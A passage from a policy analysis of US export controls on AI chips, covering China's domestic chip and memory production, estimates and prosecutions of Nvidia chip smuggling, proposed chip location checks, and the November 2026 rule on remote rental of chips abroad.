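The history of encryption only partly supports his argument. Hoffman and colleagues describe Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. It went from almost nothing to half of the European internet banking market in about four years, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. But the number of foreign products was growing while the internet was creating new demand everywhere, and the researchers left separating the effect of the controls from the effect of that demand to future work. Lewis says that American companies outcompeted their foreign rivals once the controls ended, so even if the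 controls created competitors, many did not last.

The satellite case is closer to chipmaking tools because it involved hardware that took money and years to replace. It can support either side of the argument about the MATCH Act. The replacements came from allies, which suggests that the United States should not act alone. But the Europeans were reacting to a rule that restricted where they could sell a whole satellite if it contained even a few American parts, and the bill's zero-percent rule would do the same to chipmaking tools. That would give ASML and Tokyo Electron a strong reason to design American parts out of their machines, and Washington would lose leverage if they succeeded.

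ASML makes the same argument about China, saying that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since China provides about 20% of its sales this year, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy the best foreign tool has little reason to test an unproven local one. If it can't buy that tool, a local toolmaker gains a customer and the income and production experience it needs to improve.

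The effect should matter least for the tools that are hardest to make. Lewis allows that a few controls have worked, such as those on the design of military jet engine components, which protected know-how as much as products. EUV lithography is more like jet engines than like drones or encryption software, because so much of it depends on tacit knowledge. Even with a strong incentive, building a substitute for such a tool may take many years.

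Lewis's argument also assumes that China would have gone on buying foreign tools if Washington had allowed it. The 2015 finding gives some reason to doubt this, since a Chinese company had developed a comparable etching tool more than seven years before the sweeping controls of October 2022. A licence requirement was already in force, so Lewis could attribute that company to American controls too. But that requirement was much lighter than the later controls, and China had its own reasons for wanting to make chips.

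## How far China can make its own AI chips

In 2015 a Chinese company could match an outdated American standard for one chipmaking tool. Making AI chips without foreign help is much harder, because every stage has to work at once. News reports of Chinese progress also tend to mix up three achievements. A laboratory demonstration shows that a method works. A first product is something a customer can use, usually made in small numbers and at a high cost. Volume production, the only one of the three that adds much to China's computing power, means making enough of the product, with few enough failures, to supply an industry.

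### How SMIC prints fine patterns without EUV

SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy EUV machines, so it makes its best chips with DUV machines. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Rayleigh formula, one DUV exposure prints lines about 43 nanometres wide, compared with about 12 nanometres for EUV. SMIC compensates with multiple patterning, which builds one layer of a chip from several rounds of printing and etching.

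In the simplest version, engineers split the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The new lines must land within a few nanometres of their intended positions, or they may touch their neighbours.

Another version largely avoids this alignment problem. The factory prints a line, deposits a thin film on both sides of it and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls. Repeating the process gives four walls for each printed line, which reduces 43 nanometres to about 11, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print. But this produces only regular parallel lines, so the factory needs further masks to cut them into circuits.

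Every round adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection steps. In the earlier example, 61% of chips survived 500 steps that were each 99.9% reliable. With 200 more such steps, 50% would survive. The extra rounds also take up machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers.

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, depends on this process. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the processor, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. Multiple patterning probably explains only part of that delay, since TSMC also made its first "7-nanometre" chips with DUV machines.

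SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20% denser than N+3, and thinks the company will get no further than a "5-nanometre" equivalent before the end of the decade.

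### Yield and wafer output

SMIC does not publish its yield, but Huawei's designs suggest that it is low. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of them reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each. A common formula shows why a designer would shrink them:

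yield = e<sup>−D × A</sup>

Here D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and 18% of the 665-square-millimetre ones.

Even a yield of 35% would give Huawei enough processors. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a 35% yield, about 50 of them would work, which is enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Making a million Ascend 950s a year would therefore take 40,000 wafers, or about 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. Low yield makes each Ascend expensive, but the shortage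 of Ascends is due to a lack of memory.

### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer.

CXMT is only beginning volume production of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, put the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is also two generations behind the best.

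Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor dies. The 950DT has HBM and can move 4 terabytes of data a second. The 950PR probably uses cheaper, more plentiful memory and moves only 1.6 terabytes a second. Huawei intends the 950PR for the stage of inference when a model processes the user's question, which puts less strain on memory than generating the answer does.

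### Chinese lithography machines

In July, Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China has begun to produce its own immersion DUV machines, which keep water between the lens and the wafer. The machines are moving toward limited commercial use. In time they could protect SMIC if it lost access to ASML's machines or spare parts, but they would not let it print finer patterns than its existing ASML machines can.

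EUV is at a much earlier stage. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, October 2026) describes a prototype from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, which says 90% of the light source is Chinese. The system is three to five years from mass production. It produces just over 15 watts and can run for 100 hours without stopping, while ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). Other things being equal, a 15-watt source takes nearly 17 times as long to expose a wafer as a 250-watt one. A working machine also needs mirrors, which even ASML has to buy from a single supplier. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

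| Technology | Stage in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's N+3 process | Volume production | About half the transistor density of the TSMC process Nvidia uses |
| CXMT's HBM | Early volume production | Small quantities, two generations behind |
| Immersion DUV machines | First product | Few machines, little record in factories |
| EUV light source | Laboratory demonstration | Too little power, and only one part of the machine |

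### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI's median estimate is that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips. To compare their computing power, Epoch AI converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950 does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 does 1,979 trillion, so an Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100. The older Ascend 910C has no hardware for 8-bit operations of this kind, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit operations. Epoch AI's total for Huawei implies that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

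| | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950, both versions | 1,070,000 | 0.51 | 540,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All Ascends | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5,900,000 | 3.9 | 23,000,000 |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power in total. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will have about 13% of the world market for high-end AI chips in 2026. That larger figure is a share of chips, not of computing power, so a weak chip counts as much as a strong one.

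The calculation probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because it uses theoretical speeds. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI says that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

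Doubling Huawei's output with the same mix of chips would raise its share only to about 8%. The result depends much more on which memory one counts as available to Huawei:

| Memory included | Ascends | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, including stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Chinese memory of any kind | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
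| Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 | 0.5% |

The middle row depends on the 950PR's memory being Chinese, which is likely but unconfirmed. The 910Cs make up nearly 40% of Huawei's computing power for the year, and Huawei can't keep making them in such numbers once the foreign memory runs out. Total Ascend output therefore overstates how self-sufficient China is.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The share would be 3.2% measured by memory bandwidth, which limits some kinds of inference more than arithmetic does. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

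### Huawei's plans for catching up

Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months at its Connect conference in September 2026. Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to the same article.

Huawei can compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 Ascend chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Every chip in the Nvidia rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. In Huawei's system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so performance depends on how well software assigns related work to nearby chips. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge them.

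Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This could greatly increase how many transistors fit in a given area without EUV. Huawei has started with phone chips and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Large AI chips are harder to stack because both layers have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and between 1% and 2% of two-layer stacks.

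American controls do little to block LogicFolding at this stage. Chinese companies can still import most of the tools for aligning and bonding two layers, and China has decades of experience in packaging chips. The controls have more effect on the tools that etch vertical holes through the silicon and fill them with metal to connect the layers. Huawei will probably need more of these connections if it stacks three or more layers.

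### Orders placed with foreign foundries

A Chinese designer can avoid SMIC's limits by having a foreign foundry make its chips. American rules forbid this for powerful AI chips, but a foundry can't easily tell how a customer will use a design or how fast the finished chip will be. In 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that foundries had relied largely on what customers told them about a chip's performance.

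BIS responded in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries now have to presume that any processor made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a controlled AI chip. They could clear an order without a licence in three ways:

- The designer has approved or authorised status under the American rules and attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
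- The foundry verifies the chip itself.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

Smaller designers without approved status mostly relied on checks by the foundry or the packaging company, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. The November 2026 rule removed both options for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now need approved or authorised status, or the foundry needs a licence. A company located in China or with a Chinese parent cannot be an authorised designer, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains.

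이 describes the scheme that the change is meant to stop. Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, which divides an AI chip into parts that each have too few transistors to reach the limit and orders them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Buyers in the 1990s did something similar when they built clusters from computers that were each below the export limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) addresses the problem by considering who designed the chip as well as what is in it.

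Someone could still hide Chinese ownership of a company based in a country the rule doesn't name. The change also makes business harder for genuine designers in Singapore or Malaysia. 이 reports concern about lost orders at Korean foundries and packaging companies.

### Did the controls speed China up?

Before the controls, Nvidia had 90% of China's market for AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's chief executive now puts its share at zero. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, and that its forecast for 2026 is based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, links the controls to faster Chinese chip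 production. This is plausible because customers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips will find their faults and help Huawei fix them.

But Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise simply because Nvidia has left it. According to the trade publication Forkast, Bernstein Research expects Chinese suppliers' share to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and their capacity to exceed Chinese demand by 2028. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures unless Chinese demand stays small or buyers accept much weaker chips.

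China also wanted its own chips well before October 2022. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. On this reading, the controls made an existing ambition harder to achieve by cutting Huawei off from TSMC, foreign HBM and EUV. Huawei's Ascend chips support this, since by Epoch AI's measure the 910C, whose dies are larger and often made in Taiwan, is faster than the newer chip that relies on SMIC.

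The two readings are compatible. The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips while restricting the supply. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so for now the limit on supply matters more. This could change around 2030 if Chinese suppliers use the money and experience they are gaining to make better memory and chipmaking machines.

Encryption spread much faster. Programmers were running DES as software within about 15 months of its publication, and by 1999 Hoffman and colleagues had counted hundreds of foreign encryption products. Four years after the first AI chip controls, Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022.

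Foreign programmers also had a fixed goal. Once they had a sound cipher with a 128-bit key, nobody could search all its keys, however much American products improved. Huawei, by contrast, has to keep up with Nvidia as Nvidia's chips improve. It plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's theoretical advantage per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027.

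## Smuggled chips

Huawei can't make enough AI chips to meet Chinese demand, and Nvidia's are faster. Chinese buyers therefore have good reason to pay extra for chips that Nvidia isn't allowed to sell them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) adds that American chips are more plentiful than the legal alternatives and have more mature software (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025).

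### How restricted chips reach China

Smuggling usually begins with a sale that looks legal. A company outside China buys servers and tells the seller it will use them itself. The buyer may be a shell company that exists only to place the order, or a cloud company with real data centres. Brokers then send some or all of the servers on to China, where resellers find buyers for them.

Reselling these chips is not a crime in China, so resellers can advertise. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects what journalists found in 2024. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors online, and The New York Times nearly 100 shops. Many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month, but one described an order for 2,000. A reseller may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

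CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because they underestimate how many tactics smugglers have and how much harder those tactics are to stop when combined.

Tighter rules can also increase smuggling. In April 2025, Washington began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that Chinese companies had been buying legally. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips by July. The B200, from Nvidia's much faster Blackwell generation, was both the most sought-after and the easiest to find. Some buyers may have ended up with better chips than the H20s they had lost access to.

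### How many chips

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. By June 2025, it estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Press reports suggested between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. A computer repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the spread is wide, with limits of fewer than 8,000 chips if the two lowest figures are multiplied and 1.8 million if the two highest are.

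Epoch AI made a newer estimate in April 2026 by combining two others. For the first, it adapted the CNAS method to estimate the trade from the Chinese end, which gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. For the second, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000, and the combined estimate was 660,000.

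| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk, using the CNAS figure for 2024 | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimators consider each bracketed range 90% likely to contain the true figure. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the later chips were Blackwells.

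If the estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At the top of Epoch AI's range, they would make up most of it. The estimated 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025 would be more than half of what Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI used the CNAS model for half of its work, and some of the same cases appear at both ends of Epoch AI's calculation. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose 25%, with a likely range of 10% to 80%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true total would be ten times what investigators have found if the share is 10%, but only a quarter larger if it is 80%.

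### What prosecutors have found

The cases that Epoch AI lists involve nearly 160,000 chips, with the computing power of about 280,000 H100s. Most of that comes from two of them:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | About 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 | 111,000 | Press comparison of its imports with its stock |
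| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | 1,600 | Allegation |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Allegation |
| Seven others | About 25,000 | 25,000 | Mostly press reports |

In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department accuses employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The indictment gives a figure of only $510 million for servers that reached China, all in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the company could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers diverted most of its orders to China. A court has yet to test these charges.

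If only the $510 million worth reached China, and Megaspeed can account for all its chips, the listed cases come to fewer than 60,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate. The cases are therefore good evidence that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled. The larger totals may well be right, since successful smugglers don't appear in indictments, but they depend on the guess about how much smuggling is detected.

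New cases keep appearing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be more than 7,000 chips.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company in Singapore and was a large Nvidia customer. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia counted the GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 might be in China, in storage, or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

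American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Also in June, the officials made an in-person check in Singapore with the local police, according to the broadcaster CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

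BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List only in November 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. It listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

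On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Senators also questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his relationship with its former chief executive, Alice Huang.

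Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

Some senators also blamed the government. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

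### One copy and many units

Each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, so the effect of smuggling depends on how many chips get through. If officials seize one, the buyer loses that power and has to pay for another chip. The encryption program PGP could be copied, so one copy leaving the United States was enough to make it available abroad, and seizing a thousand others would have changed nothing.

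A smuggled chip also costs money to run. Servers holding 660,000 H100s would draw about 840 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips would use less power for the same work, but the owner would still need a data centre. The owner also can't openly ask Nvidia to repair a smuggled chip, which will fail or become obsolete within a few years.

Smugglers also have to keep up with a growing total. If T is the world's AI computing power at the start of a year, g the factor by which it grows during the year, and d the share of existing chips that wear out, then holding a share s of the total requires smuggling

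N = s × T × (g − 1 + d)

By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips in China made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents. If that total doubles each year while a tenth of the chips wear out, smugglers would need to bring in 726,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 (0.03 × 22 million × 1.1) to keep the share at 3%. Doubling is plausible, since Nvidia alone is likely to add about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

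| Year | World total at year end | Smuggled during the year to hold 3% | Share if smuggling stays at 480,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 44 million | 726,000 | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 88 million | 1.45 million | 1.6% |
| 2028 | 176 million | 2.9 million | 1.0% |

All these quantities are in H100-equivalents. If smugglers obtained the same amount of computing power each year as in 2025, their share of total computing power would fall by two-thirds in three years. PGP's foreign users faced no similar loss, because the software's usefulness to them did not depend on having a share of a total.

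Better chips make the smugglers' task easier than the table suggests. Nvidia's average chip in 2026 has the computing power of 3.9 H100s, so smugglers would need about 186,000 of them to get 726,000 H100-equivalents. That is fewer than the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks they moved in 2025. If the average chip became one and a half times as powerful each year, they would need about 248,000 chips in 2027 and 331,000 in 2028, so the number to hide would grow by a third a year instead of doubling.

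A small share of the world's computing power can matter a great deal if one developer holds it. Epoch AI compares its figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents to all the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. Reports of sellers with a few dozen chips each suggest that much of China's smuggled computing power is scattered among many owners, who can't easily combine it to train one model. But a scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one could supply a single big cluster.

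### Inspections

BIS can send officials to a buyer's premises for an end-use check, to see whether the goods are there and who is using them. The Megaspeed case shows that inspectors have to count the chips and compare the number with everything the company has bought. Nvidia also inspects customers. A $120 million order from a broker who called himself William was large enough to require a visit from its staff, but Epoch AI still lists those 2,400 chips as diverted.

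The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter rules, says BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling. The Megaspeed case partly supports this claim, since 17 months passed between the visit in Singapore and the listing, though gathering evidence abroad is slow for any agency. Nvidia's output for 2026 would fill more than 700,000 eight-chip servers, and officials can visit only a small fraction of them.

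CSIS would shift some of the work to the companies that sell and ship the chips. It proposes that the government certify distributors, and that distributors use only approved shippers, with electronic documents that are harder to forge. BIS has already begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where it sees a high risk of diversion.

### The Chip Security Act

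The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to use a "chip security mechanism" to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a physical audit or a technical check of the chip's location.

One kind of location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device cannot answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location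 Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to identify a building but easily precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but inspectors would then have a reason to visit.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has no written confirmation from them, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

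Nvidia has also argued that kill switches and secret backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports. This is a serious objection to a switch that disables a chip remotely. It applies less to a location check, which only requires the chip to answer a message, although any added feature could have flaws.

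Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. Rehman also criticises giving the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, smugglers could move another 480,000 H100-equivalents in that time. The requirement would also do nothing about chips already in China.

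Nvidia has started to act before Congress does. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying where chips are (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no starting date. The software monitors just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the number Nvidia is likely to make this year. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the software if that helped them get approval to buy.

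As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it into the annual defence bill with two other export control measures, including the MATCH Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, gave the last approval the leaders needed on December 3, shortly before Huang's hearing. Congress had not released the final text, so the requirements could still change.

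## Renting chips in data centres abroad

A Chinese company that rents AI chips in Malaysia doesn't have to smuggle them into China. A data centre in Malaysia buys the chips legally and keeps them, and the company uses them over the internet. Until November 2026, American export law generally allowed this, even if the company could not have bought the same chips itself.

### How a company uses a chip it never imports

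A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia by signing a contract with a cloud provider for a number of chips and a period of time. Its engineers log in from Beijing or Shanghai, upload their training program and data, train the model on the rented chips, and download its weights at the end, so only files cross a border. A model with 600 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes and can be downloaded in 80 minutes at one gigabit per second.

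Export law did not cover remote chip rental because it regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly considered that an American company was not exporting software if it let foreigners run a program on its server but not download it.

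That position became much more important once the chip controls began. A company based in China needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it didn't need one to rent identical chips there from a Malaysian company.

### What Chinese companies have rented

Journalists have uncovered several large deals. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home. In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million to be used by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent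 was using Blackwells in Japan through a company called Datasection.

The table's last column compares each site with the limit BIS has since set. It assumes eight H100s in each Malaysian server and counts a Blackwell as 2.3 H100s.

| Chinese user | Place | Chips at the site | Multiple of the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company | Malaysia | About 300 servers | 3 |
| INF Tech | Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | 7 |
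| Tencent | Near Osaka | About 15,000 Blackwells | 45 |

The Financial Times also reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. Rental contracts are private, so it is much harder to estimate how many chips Chinese companies rent than how many Nvidia sells.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.)

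The rule still regulates the chip rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide on applications case by case.

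The main terms, as Morrison Foerster and BIS describe them, are these:

- Limit: Compute is "significant" above 12 million TPP, adding together the scores of all the chips involved.
- Linked data centres: Several sites count as one if a network lets them share work and copy data as a single system. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings.
- Later changes: If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips and passes the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence then.
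- Foreign equipment: Putting a covered American chip inside a foreign-made server does not exempt it, however small its share of the server's value.
- Existing services: Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".
- Exemption: No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user.

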